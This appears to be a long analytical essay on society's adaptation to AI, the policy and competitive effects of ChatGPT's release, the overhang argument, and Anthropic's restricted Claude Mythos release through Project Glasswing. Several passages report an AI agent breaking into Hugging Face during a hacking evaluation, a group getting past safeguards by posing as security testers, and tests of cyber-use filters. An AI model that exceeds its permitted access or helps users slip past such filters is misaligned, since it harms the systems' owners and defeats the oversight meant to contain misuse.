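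Some universities then changed their assessments. The University of Sydney now divides assessment into supervised work, where it can control the use of AI, and open work, where students may use it. In the United States, some university shops reported large increases in sales of paper booklets for handwritten exams. This adaptation should keep working as models improve, because supervised exams, unlike detectors, don't have to be updated for each new model.

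Supervised exams can show that pupils have learned less, but someone still has to change how they study. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested how chatbots affect learning among nearly a thousand secondary school pupils in Turkey. Pupils who practised maths with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot solved more of the practice problems, but then scored 17 per cent lower in an exam without it than pupils who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

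### The case for slow diffusion

Schools needed about two years to go from banning a chatbot to redesigning assessment. Narayanan and Kapoor think society will usually have that kind of time. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because a better model does not change much by itself. Companies have to build products with it, and people and organisations have to adopt those products and reorganise their work around them. Each of these steps can happen only so fast. In August 2024, about 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but by one estimate it assisted with at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

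Like Wildavsky, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to aim for resilience. They prefer defences outside the model, such as email filters. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, but a filter can check the email's sender and links. They also think that drastic restrictions meant to keep a superintelligence under control would do more harm than good if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

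The advice to build such defences is sound even if their forecast is wrong. The forecast is less reassuring about misuse. A hospital adopts AI slowly because it has to consider patients, regulators and old computer systems, but a fraudster needs only a subscription or an open-weight model. Slow organisations can also be late to defend themselves, as were the institutions that kept using voiceprints. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly reject the possibility of a sudden leap in AI's abilities, so their argument offers little help to anyone who thinks one is likely.

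### Does practice against weak persuaders help against strong ones?

Political campaigns reportedly now use AI to hold text conversations with voters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. British adults rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI, without knowing which, and then rated their agreement again.

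The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI models still moved people's views 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a later experiment, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI and studying what it would have written in their place. They then used more facts, but were not significantly more persuasive than before. The AI lost its advantage only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater.

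Coaching did not help experts match a stronger system, but they were practising how to persuade people rather than how to resist persuasion. The people being persuaded matter more for society's robustness. They took part between October 2025 and May 2026, three years after ChatGPT's release, and AI still moved their views by about 14 points compared with a chat about something else. Among those who began by opposing a policy, 48 per cent ended up supporting it. Everyday contact with chatbots had not made them immune. It may have made them somewhat more resistant, but the main results can't settle this because they do not compare people who had used AI a lot with people who had not.

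Persuasion can teach people something true, but participants were poor at noticing when a persuader's claims were false, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend less on the audience than on the people who build and deploy the models. Forgetting provides some protection. Five to ten months later, the effect of the AI conversations had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, though forgetting would not protect voters from a campaign that talks to them the day before an election.

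A short warning seems to protect people from AI persuasion better than years of casual use. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans talked about politics with a model instructed to change their minds. Some first read a few sentences explaining that people can prompt AI to persuade or manipulate, and that it may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in their views by about 48 per cent, without significantly reducing their general trust in AI.

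If everyday use had already taught people this lesson, the warning should have added little. Perhaps they knew it but needed a reminder. Either way, awareness helped only when someone prompted it at the right moment. The study has not yet been peer reviewed. Orchinik and Rand also measured opinions immediately after the conversation, so the protection may fade, as it does with other inoculations.

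General knowledge of AI may matter less for resisting manipulation. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants played the part of a language model being trained. The exercise raised their AI literacy scores and helped them resist manipulation, but the scores did not predict how far the AI persuaded them. So surveys showing that people understand AI better are poor evidence that they are safer.

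### The missing control group

Researchers cannot know whether early exposure made society more robust, because there is no similar society without it to compare. ChatGPT became available in most countries at almost the same time, and those that blocked it usually had their own chatbots or differed in many other ways. Italy suspended ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023, which was too short for habits or institutions to diverge.

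Comparing one year with another doesn't establish whether society has become more robust, because the models and the people changed together. If fraud losses double while voice cloning becomes four times as effective, people may have adapted a great deal. Losses may also stay flat because criminals have found something easier.

To test whether society has become more robust, researchers could keep an open-weight model from 2023 and use it every year to run the same simulated scam on a new representative sample. If fewer people fell for it each year, society would have become more robust to that capability. This would not show whether exposure to AI was the reason, since banks and news programmes also teach people about scams.

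A randomised trial could test whether early exposure to weak AI helps people resist scams that use stronger AI. Researchers could recruit people who rarely use AI and give a random half of them six months of regular practice with a weak system. Both groups would then face simulated scams, some using the weak system and some using a much stronger one that neither group had encountered. The results would show whether any benefit from practice carried over to the stronger system. If 10 per cent of people without practice fell for a scam and practice reduced that to 8 per cent, the trial would need about 3,200 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

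Such a trial would not measure changes in institutions, since one customer's practice does not alter how her bank checks payments. To measure those, researchers would have to randomise whole banks, schools or towns. Developers could make this much easier. They often release a new feature in some places before others, and if they chose the order by lottery, the places still waiting would serve as a temporary control group.

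## Did early public release of AI bring better rules or a faster race?

The release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 had no control group either, but laws and company decisions have dates, so researchers can compare what politicians and rival companies were already doing before the release with what they did afterwards.

As Altman acknowledged in his 2023 essay, a release can bring both better rules and a faster race. Whether society gains or loses time depends on which effect is larger. For example, if a release brings good rules forward by two years and dangerous AI forward by one, society gains a year.

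### Europe's law was already under way

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The draft regulated uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and mostly ignored the models behind them. That left out general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of work and which other companies build into their products. According to Deccan Herald's *How nations are losing a global race to tackle AI's harms* (2023), ChatGPT "blindsided" EU policymakers. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2023) thought the timing of ChatGPT's release was fortunate, because the European Parliament was still debating the law and could add to it.

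Risto Uuk calls that story incomplete in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (2026). He worked on these provisions for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. The institute and others pointed out the gap in August 2021. Slovenia, then chairing the member states' talks, suggested separate treatment for general-purpose AI that November, and France pressed the point through 2022.

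The EU member states adopted their common position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT came out and too soon for it to have shaped the text. According to the Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022), some requirements for high-risk systems would also have applied to general-purpose AI that might become part of such systems, but the details would have had to wait for a later legal act, a consultation and a study of the likely effects.

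Parliament went much further in June 2023, with separate rules for the most general models, and the final deal that December kept two levels of duties. All developers of general-purpose models must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material, and most must also document the model for regulators and customers. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must also test them against attack, reduce the risks, report incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity, as Fortune (2023) reported. ChatGPT probably made these duties stronger, but some version of them would have existed without it. Uuk helped to shape the provisions, so he has a stake in this account, but the dates support it.

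The Commission had learned little from earlier, smaller releases. OpenAI's customers had been using GPT-3 for ten months when the draft appeared. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who was advising the Commission, sent back 20 pages of comments and warned that the draft's list of high-risk uses left out most AI systems. The model behind the first ChatGPT was closely related to models OpenAI was already selling, but any politician could try ChatGPT for free. Although a developer can learn a lot from a few hundred customers, lawmakers seem to have needed a release to everyone.

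The same release also created opponents of the rules. By October 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy had come out against strict regulation of general-purpose models because they feared it would hurt their own start-ups. Mistral, the best-known French one, was founded only that April. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* describes whether to regulate the developers of these models at all as one of the most heavily lobbied questions in the final talks. *Time* reported in 2023 that OpenAI had also lobbied EU officials the year before, urging them not to treat its general-purpose models as high-risk in themselves.

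Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, saw the result as a shift from reacting to AI to governing it in advance, but they questioned how well anyone could enforce it. The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission had to wait another year for the power to demand changes to a model, order its removal from the market or fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

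### Washington, Bletchley and the American states

For years Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had travelled to Washington to explain AI to Congress, usually to only a few aides. After ChatGPT's release, lawmakers filled the room. In the first half of 2023 Altman met more than 100 members of Congress, according to Deccan Herald, and many of the 169 lobbyists working for Microsoft and Google discussed AI legislation with lawmakers and the White House. "We're not experts," said Ted Lieu, a congressman who had hosted a dinner for Altman and more than 50 colleagues.

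Lawmakers were learning about the technology largely from the companies they might regulate. The White House asked Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to draft their own safety promises, asked Microsoft to add to its first suggestions, and announced the final promises in July 2023. These included testing by outsiders, which most of the companies were already doing.

President Biden went further that October with an executive order that required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and share their safety test results. Both exposure to real AI systems and a film influenced the order. Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had seen fake AI images of himself and his dog and had heard how software could clone a voice. Reed added that a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain had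 added to Biden's worries.

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He could do so without Congress because it had never made the order law.

Britain hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Delegates from 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a statement on AI's promise and its potential for catastrophe, and agreed to meet again. At the same time, Britain set up an institute to test advanced models, which it still does. Deccan Herald overlooked the institute when it dismissed the agreement as "a deal to keep talking". At the third summit, in Paris in February 2025, the hosts emphasized investment much more than safety, and neither Britain nor the United States signed the main declaration.

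American states began to regulate AI where Congress had not. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed the bill and called for federal rules instead, and the governor vetoed it. In 2025 California passed a narrower law, SB 53. It requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but they do not need permission to release a model. New York and Illinois followed with transparency laws.

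By then the industry had far more money to spend on politics. In 2023 one technology lobby group announced a $25 million campaign to promote AI's benefits. In 2025 a new political fund, Leading the Future, started with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's law. But the companies had lost a fight that July, when the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposal to stop states from regulating AI for up to ten years.

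### Did concern rise with use?

The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. In separate surveys, it has asked whether they have ever used ChatGPT.

| Year | More concerned than excited | Have used ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | – |
| 2022 (December) | 38% | – |
| 2023 | 52% | 18% |
| 2024 | 51% | 23% |
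| 2025 | 50% | 34% |

Concern among Americans rose by 14 points in the eight months after December 2022, when few people had tried ChatGPT. It then held steady while the share who had used ChatGPT nearly doubled, so news about AI probably worried people more than using it did. Concern rose in other countries too. Ipsos polls across about 30 countries found that the share of people who were nervous about AI products rose from 39 per cent in late 2021 to 52 per cent in 2023.

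Public concern about AI did not easily lead to legislation. In Pew's 2024 survey, 58 per cent of Americans were more concerned that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and only 21 per cent that it would go too far. Congress still passed no general law on AI safety. Many people can hold an opinion without voting on it, and politicians risk little by ignoring such an opinion.

### Focusing events

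In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied how "focusing events" break that kind of stalemate. A focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, it does harm or reveals that greater harm is possible, and the public and policymakers learn about it at almost the same time. Congress had argued for some 14 years about who should pay for oil spills when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. The Oil Pollution Act became law in August 1990.

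A disaster draws attention, but whether it leads to a law depends partly on whether someone has a plan ready. Birkland found that earthquakes did more than hurricanes to change American policy, partly because an organised group of scientists and engineers had proposals ready about earthquakes, while hurricanes had no comparable group.

ChatGPT's release partly fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It was sudden, and everyone heard about it at once, but it caused no disaster. It had the most effect in Brussels, where negotiators were already working on a bill with a known gap. In Washington, where no comparable bill was close to passing, it led to hearings, voluntary promises and an executive order that lasted 15 months.

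Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the weak response in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). He wrote that people who wanted stronger rules could see where AI was heading, but to anyone who looked only at its current abilities, it seemed "similar perhaps to the latest consumer app or cryptocurrency". That made it hard to persuade politicians to act. It also made it hard to know what to ask them for, which is a version of the Collingridge dilemma. Amodei found the same problem inside Anthropic. When the company wrote fixed safety requirements for future models, requirements that hardly mattered could take up 95 per cent of the effort, and the list left out some of the biggest risks.

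Anthropic therefore supported disclosure laws, including those in California, New York and Illinois, hoping they would produce the evidence for better rules later. Amodei thinks that evidence arrived with Claude Mythos Preview and its skill at finding security flaws. He now wants qualified outsiders to test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed, much as it can ground an unsafe aircraft.

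Amodei has an interest here, since Anthropic made the model he treats as the turning point and would probably handle mandatory testing more easily than a new competitor. But his explanation fits the record, and it counts against the claim that exposure at low stakes leads to good rules, because legislators have little reason to act when mistakes do little harm.

The American government responded much faster to the security incidents of 2026 than it had to three years of everyday use. Trump, who had revoked Biden's order, issued one of his own, which Amodei welcomed as a small step towards a larger role for government. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend foreign users' access to two of its strongest models on 12 June, a day after the date it gives for Amodei's essay.

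A month later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. The evaluation group METR confirmed the break-in that August. The White House then sent OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a draft framework for testing frontier models, which Zvi Mowshowitz described in *AI #179 Part 2* as voluntary in name only. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, but no court can enforce it.

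The incidents prompted quick action, including one binding restriction, but no act of Congress by early October. Rules made overnight can also be poor. Amodei had asked for safeguards against arbitrary decisions, and cutting off every foreign user is a much blunter measure than testing a model for four specific dangers.

Neither incident came from a public release. Anthropic had kept Mythos from most users, and OpenAI's agents were taking part in an evaluation. Politicians reacted to what they learned about systems that few people could use. If a credible demonstration can persuade a government, a developer has less need to release a dangerous capability to everyone to educate politicians. Years of using ChatGPT may have made officials quicker to believe such a demonstration, but nobody has measured that.

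### How fast laws move

The EU's AI Act took 32 months to get from the European Commission's draft to a political deal, and another 32 months passed before the Commission could enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Svenja Hahn, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the law, said in 2023, "We will always be lagging behind the speed of technology."

Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that the lead in AI capability changed hands after a median of about seven weeks. At that rate, it would have changed hands about 27 times between ChatGPT's release and the start of enforcement.

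That comparison makes the problem look slightly worse than it is. A new leading model may be only a little better than the last, and a law does not need rewriting each time if its duties apply to any model that passes a threshold. The AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations, and the Commission can adjust that figure. Lawmakers also left the details to a code of practice, which nearly a thousand people and organisations helped to draft. The law needs changing only when models start to do something lawmakers did not plan for, as happened between 2021 and 2023.

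Amodei writes that in four years, models have gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. He thinks that even the recent wave of policy is at least a year behind. If a legislature starts work only when a danger is obvious, AI may pose a different danger by the time the law passes.

### Google's alarm

Google had announced a chatbot called LaMDA in May 2021 but had not opened it to the general public, partly because it feared that wrong or offensive answers would damage its reputation. Three weeks after ChatGPT came out, the *New York Times* reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red". In January 2023 the newspaper described an internal presentation that proposed to "recalibrate" how much risk the company would accept when releasing AI.

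Google announced its own public chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, one day before Microsoft unveiled its chatbot in Bing. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance", referring to Google.

That April, Bloomberg reported that some Google employees who had tried Bard before its launch thought it was not ready, and that one had called it a pathological liar. It also reported that the head of Google's AI ethics team had overruled a risk assessment that advised against the launch. Google replied that responsible AI remained a top priority. Bloomberg's report is the most direct evidence that ChatGPT made a competitor less careful, because it concerns one company's decision to launch a particular product within a few months of ChatGPT's release.

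OpenAI knew that launching GPT-4 might speed up competition. The company wrote in the model's system card that it had asked expert forecasters about this risk. They predicted that waiting another six months and publicising the model more quietly would each reduce it. OpenAI released GPT-4 without the further delay.

Investors responded quickly too. Stanford University's *AI Index* estimated that private investment in generative AI reached $25.2 billion in 2023, roughly eight times the 2022 total. Private investment in AI as a whole fell that year, so investors were partly shifting money from other kinds of AI to the kind ChatGPT had made famous. *A law for foundation models*, published by the OECD's AI policy website, credits ChatGPT's release with setting off a global race and "almost weekly announcements" of new models and uses.

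### The chatbot that Anthropic held back

Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022 but decided not to release it, at least partly to avoid starting a race. It opened Claude to customers in March 2023, after ChatGPT had already started one. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has since said that the company lost the lead in consumer AI because of that decision, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*.

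In *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner discuss how governments and companies can make their promises about AI believable, and use this decision as an example. One way is to send a costly signal, a statement or action that leaves the sender worse off if it does not keep its word. The loss may come at the start, as when a company builds expensive testing facilities, or over time. The paper puts Anthropic's delay in the second group because the company gave up revenue for as long as it waited.

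They contrasted this with OpenAI, whose detailed system card for GPT-4 was meant to show how seriously it took safety. In their view, the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed that message. They wrote that Anthropic had shown it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to spur. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* quotes the passage at greater length.

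Toner was also on OpenAI's board. Altman reprimanded her in an email for putting the company at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating it, according to Futurism's account of *New York Times* reporting. Other directors came to believe that he had misrepresented their views to try to remove her. Someone familiar with Altman's side told the *New Yorker* that he admitted being "ham-fisted" but denied manipulating anyone. The board dismissed him on 17 November 2023. He returned within five days, and Toner left the board.

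The directors who dismissed Altman said that they had lost trust in him, and the law firm that later investigated for OpenAI concluded that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. It would therefore be wrong to describe the dismissal as a fight over whether to release ChatGPT. But one of Toner's complaints does bear on staged release. In an interview summarised in *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks*, she said that the board had not known about ChatGPT in advance and found out on Twitter. If she is right, the directors had no chance to consider the release, which they had the legal power to stop.

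Anthropic's restraint was a weak signal at the time because few people outside the industry knew about it. It may even have led its main rival, OpenAI, to move faster. The *Atlantic* reported that OpenAI's managers hurried to release ChatGPT partly because they had heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. One developer's delay does little good if its competitors know about the product and expect it soon.

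### Would waiting have stored up a larger jump?

OpenAI's reply to the charge of racing rests on the idea of an overhang, a build-up of unused computing power. In a passage of the 2023 essay quoted in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the company wrote that many of its staff thought it safest for AGI to arrive early and for the "takeoff" to be slow. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. They thought an early start made a slow takeoff more likely because the overhang would be smaller.

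Suppose the computing power a developer can buy for a given sum doubles every two years. If all developers stop building larger models for six years and then resume on the same budget, their next model can use eight times as much computing power as the last. If they don't pause, they reach the same point in three smaller steps and can learn from each. Better algorithms discovered during the pause would make the jump even larger.

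This argument holds only if computing power would grow at much the same rate without demand from AI developers. Some growth would continue, since people also buy chips for games, phones and scientific research, but AI developers' demand has driven much of it. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, sold $15 billion worth of equipment to data centres in the financial year that ended in January 2023, and $115 billion worth two years later. Without the boom that followed ChatGPT, many of those chips would not exist, and a later developer could not have used them to make a sudden jump.

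The argument also assumes that little capacity was going unused in 2022. One participant in the LessWrong discussion objected that an early start leaves the largest overhang, because companies are still spending far less on computing power than they could. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, which sets out the case for OpenAI's view, accepts that a sudden increase in funding for computing power could cause a jump. ChatGPT brought in that kind of funding, so its release may have used up an overhang of capital much faster than a quieter one would have.

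A further assumption is that a year during the takeoff is worth more than a year before it. That is plausible, because researchers can test their ideas on more capable systems once they exist. But if most of the necessary work, such as training inspectors or negotiating treaties, takes decades, extra years beforehand may be worth more than a smoother takeoff. Nobody has good evidence on how to weigh the two.

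OpenAI's later conduct made its argument harder to believe. In February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was seeking as much as $7 trillion to expand the world's chip-making capacity. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* argues that this contradicted OpenAI's worry about overhang. Its author later added that the company had secured up to $1.5 trillion in computing deals in 2025.

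Strictly speaking, chips that a company uses as soon as it gets them do not create an overhang. OpenAI could say that it is adding capacity steadily and that each new model uses what is available. But the overhang argument was meant to show that an early start would make the takeoff slower. If a future model can do AI research by itself, its developer could run many more copies of it on the new chips, which would make the takeoff faster. In the same essay, OpenAI wrote that coordination between developers to slow down at critical moments would probably be important. Such coordination is also harder when each company has promised to pay for years of new data centres.

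Even if the overhang argument is sound, it justifies only training models without long pauses, not releasing them to the public. A company could build a slightly larger model every few months for its own use and still use all its computing power. A better reason for early release, separate from the overhang argument, is that the public would otherwise face a jump in capability when the company did release a model.

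### What would have happened without ChatGPT

Other companies were already close to releasing something similar. Character.AI, founded by two of LaMDA's creators, had opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022. Meta put its Galactica model online two weeks before ChatGPT's release and withdrew it after three days because it produced convincing scientific nonsense. OpenAI was already testing GPT-4. A popular chatbot would probably have appeared by the end of 2023 even if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT that November, so the release is unlikely to have brought the race forward by several years, though it could easily have done so by several months.

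It is harder to know whether a delay would have made companies compete more carefully. Google might have tested Bard for longer if no rival had threatened its search engine, or another company might have caused the same shock with a less carefully made product. Reports from inside Google show that ChatGPT changed the company's plans in early 2023, but they cannot show how careful Google would otherwise have been in 2026.

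Without ChatGPT, Europe would probably have passed something like the member states' text of December 2022, with weaker duties than the final law and the details left for later. American politicians would have had even less reason to act. But GPT-4, which alarmed many researchers in its own right, came only three and a half months after ChatGPT, so nobody can separate the political effects of the two.

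OpenAI did not plan any of this. Its managers described ChatGPT inside the company as a "low-key research preview", and according to the *Atlantic*, the highest guess in a staff bet on first-week users was 100,000. ChatGPT had a million within five days. Developers cannot reliably control how large a political effect a release will have, even when they choose its timing.

The extra time did not produce rules before the danger arrived. The Commission's enforcement powers began about four months after Anthropic had judged Mythos too risky for ordinary release, and the United States still had no equivalent powers. Early exposure may have helped more by getting governments to hire people. The EU's AI Office, created in 2024, took two years to reach about 125 staff, and Britain's testing institute had been examining models since soon after the Bletchley summit. A government that started recruiting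 only after the attack on Hugging Face would have had no staff ready to respond to it.

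## What happens to the strategy when the stakes are no longer low?

Iterative deployment assumes that each release is weak enough for its mistakes to be small. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each had a model that they thought could help attackers do serious damage, and neither gave everyone full use of it. They first offered the models' hacking capabilities to people who could repair the software that attackers might break into. Both companies were still introducing a model in stages, but the aim of limited access is to give defenders a head start, whereas supporters of public release want people to learn from a technology by using it.

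### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner called this head start an adaptation buffer. It begins when people can see clearly what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and ends when that capability is widely available.

Toner was replying to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and criminals by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models. She agreed that attackers would try to use AI, but thought it would be impossible to keep a capability from them indefinitely. Governments can watch the most advanced models, because few companies can afford to train one. But once a model can do something dangerous, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, it quickly becomes cheaper to build another that can do the same. A task that needs a world-class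 computing cluster today may run on a gaming chip in a couple of years.

She compared this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could begin by watching a few large facilities, but would end up watching anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide availability, for example by keeping their strongest models private for some months. Researchers can also start the buffer earlier by forecasting dangerous capabilities, as companies do when they test how much a model helps people make biological weapons.

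Like Bernardi and colleagues, Toner wants society to prepare for capabilities that will spread anyway, but she adds a deadline. Before a hacking capability spreads, governments could train the companies that run power and water systems, and software firms could build the best models into defensive products. Before a biological capability spreads, laboratories could screen orders for synthetic DNA, and governments could stockpile protective equipment and invest in vaccines.

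Toner doesn't claim that the buffer will be long enough. Several threats could arrive at once, or someone could discover a technique that makes models the public already has much better at hacking. Her argument also covers only people misusing AI. She is less hopeful that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control, because nobody has experience with machines more capable than people.

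### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried to use such a buffer with Claude Mythos Preview. It announced in *Project Glasswing* (7 April 2026) that the model had found thousands of severe security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it.

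Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so they could find and fix flaws before similar models spread. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

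In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including providers of power, water and healthcare. But *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, and the company had admitted only about 200.

Most security teams could not apply until 6 October, six months after the announcement. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes three levels of access. Defense Access is for people who investigate attacks and analyse malicious software. Red Team Access also allows simulated attacks on systems the user has permission to test. Specialized Access is for a few organisations that test systems such as power grids and flight controls, and Anthropic reviews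 each applicant with the American government.

Anthropic tested the access levels by giving Claude Opus 5.5 ten simulated cyber operations, with five attempts at each. Without special access, the filters stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they stopped 46 and the model completed the other four. With Red Team Access, they stopped none and the model completed 34.

A developer can therefore release one model to everyone and still stage what each person may do with it. But this relies on the developer knowing who its users are, and the group that misused Claude Code in 2025 pretended to be security testers. The 50 attempts also do not show how well the filters would work against a determined attacker who disguised each request.

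Outside experts disagreed about whether Mythos justified such caution. Simon Willison (2026) supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, thought the project was mainly superb publicity and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

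Some evidence suggests that Mythos was better, at least than earlier models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (May 2026) reported that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the simulated multi-step attacks that Britain's AI Security Institute uses as tests. It also reported that Mozilla had used Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic chose these examples, but the institute and Mozilla produced the results.

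### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Glasswing's partners found far more flaws than anyone could quickly repair. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that they verified at least 129,000 between April and July, while Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found about 5,500 more by October. More than 33,000 of these flaws were rated high or critical in severity. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that the figures came from only 33 organisations and gives a total of more than 9,300 patches. One patch can fix several flaws, so the share of flaws fixed is uncertain.

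The record is more detailed for open-source software, where Anthropic keeps a public dashboard of the flaws that Mythos and its other models have found (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | Flaws by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
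| Fixed | 629 |

The maintainers, often volunteers, had fixed 12 per cent of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. They had not yet heard about many others, because people first had to check the findings and write the reports. In May, some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down so that they had time to design patches.

Companies can patch flaws faster in code they own. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, another Anthropic product, businesses used an ordinary Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own software.

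Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck thinks the project has largely failed. He counts fixes in a ledger that Anthropic publishes alongside the dashboard. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reported 202 fixes in September. By November the number had risen only to 217, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

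The ledger probably misses many fixes. Garrity himself found 442 security records that credit Anthropic, and such records are usually published once a fix exists. But even the dashboard's higher figure of 629 is small compared with the number of flaws.

He also questions Anthropic's accuracy. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service, rated six as minor and had not yet assessed the other nine. Outside firms had confirmed 94 per cent of the findings they reviewed, but the scanning service sends its findings to maintainers without human review. Skipping that review gets reports out faster but leaves more of the checking to already overworked maintainers.

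Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws that Garrity tracked. He takes this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. It could also mean that defenders fixed the flaws in time, which was the purpose of the project, or that attackers did not yet have a model like Mythos.

Anthropic no longer expects software flaws to stay secret for long, because other models increasingly find the same ones. From January 2027 it will give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 to fix a serious flaw before publishing it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). Some serious flaws had already passed the 90-day deadline without a fix. A shorter deadline puts pressure on slow maintainers, but if they still can't keep up, attackers will learn about flaws that haven't been fixed.

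### How long is the buffer?

The buffer ends at the latest when anyone can download a model with the same capability. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are about four months behind the best models overall, and Britain's AI Security Institute put the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months. Counting from 7 April, open-weight models would match Mythos's skills between August and November 2026. But these are typical lags, and they cannot show when any particular model caught up. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

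To see what defenders could achieve in that time, suppose, purely as an illustration, that they fix half of the remaining flaws every three months. After t months they have fixed a share of

1 − 2^(−t/3).

That is 60 per cent after four months and 80 per cent after seven.

Anthropic's dashboard suggests that the real rate for open-source software is much slower. On 22 May it listed 1,596 reported flaws, of which maintainers had fixed 97. By 2 November they had fixed another 532, but the number of unfixed flaws had grown from about 1,500 to about 4,460. If the average number unfixed over that period was about 3,000, maintainers fixed roughly 3.3 per cent of them a month. At that rate they would need about 21 months to fix half.

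| Length of buffer | Fixed if half takes 3 months (illustration) | Fixed at the estimated open-source rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 60% | 12% |
| 7 months | 80% | 21% |
| 12 months | 94% | 33% |

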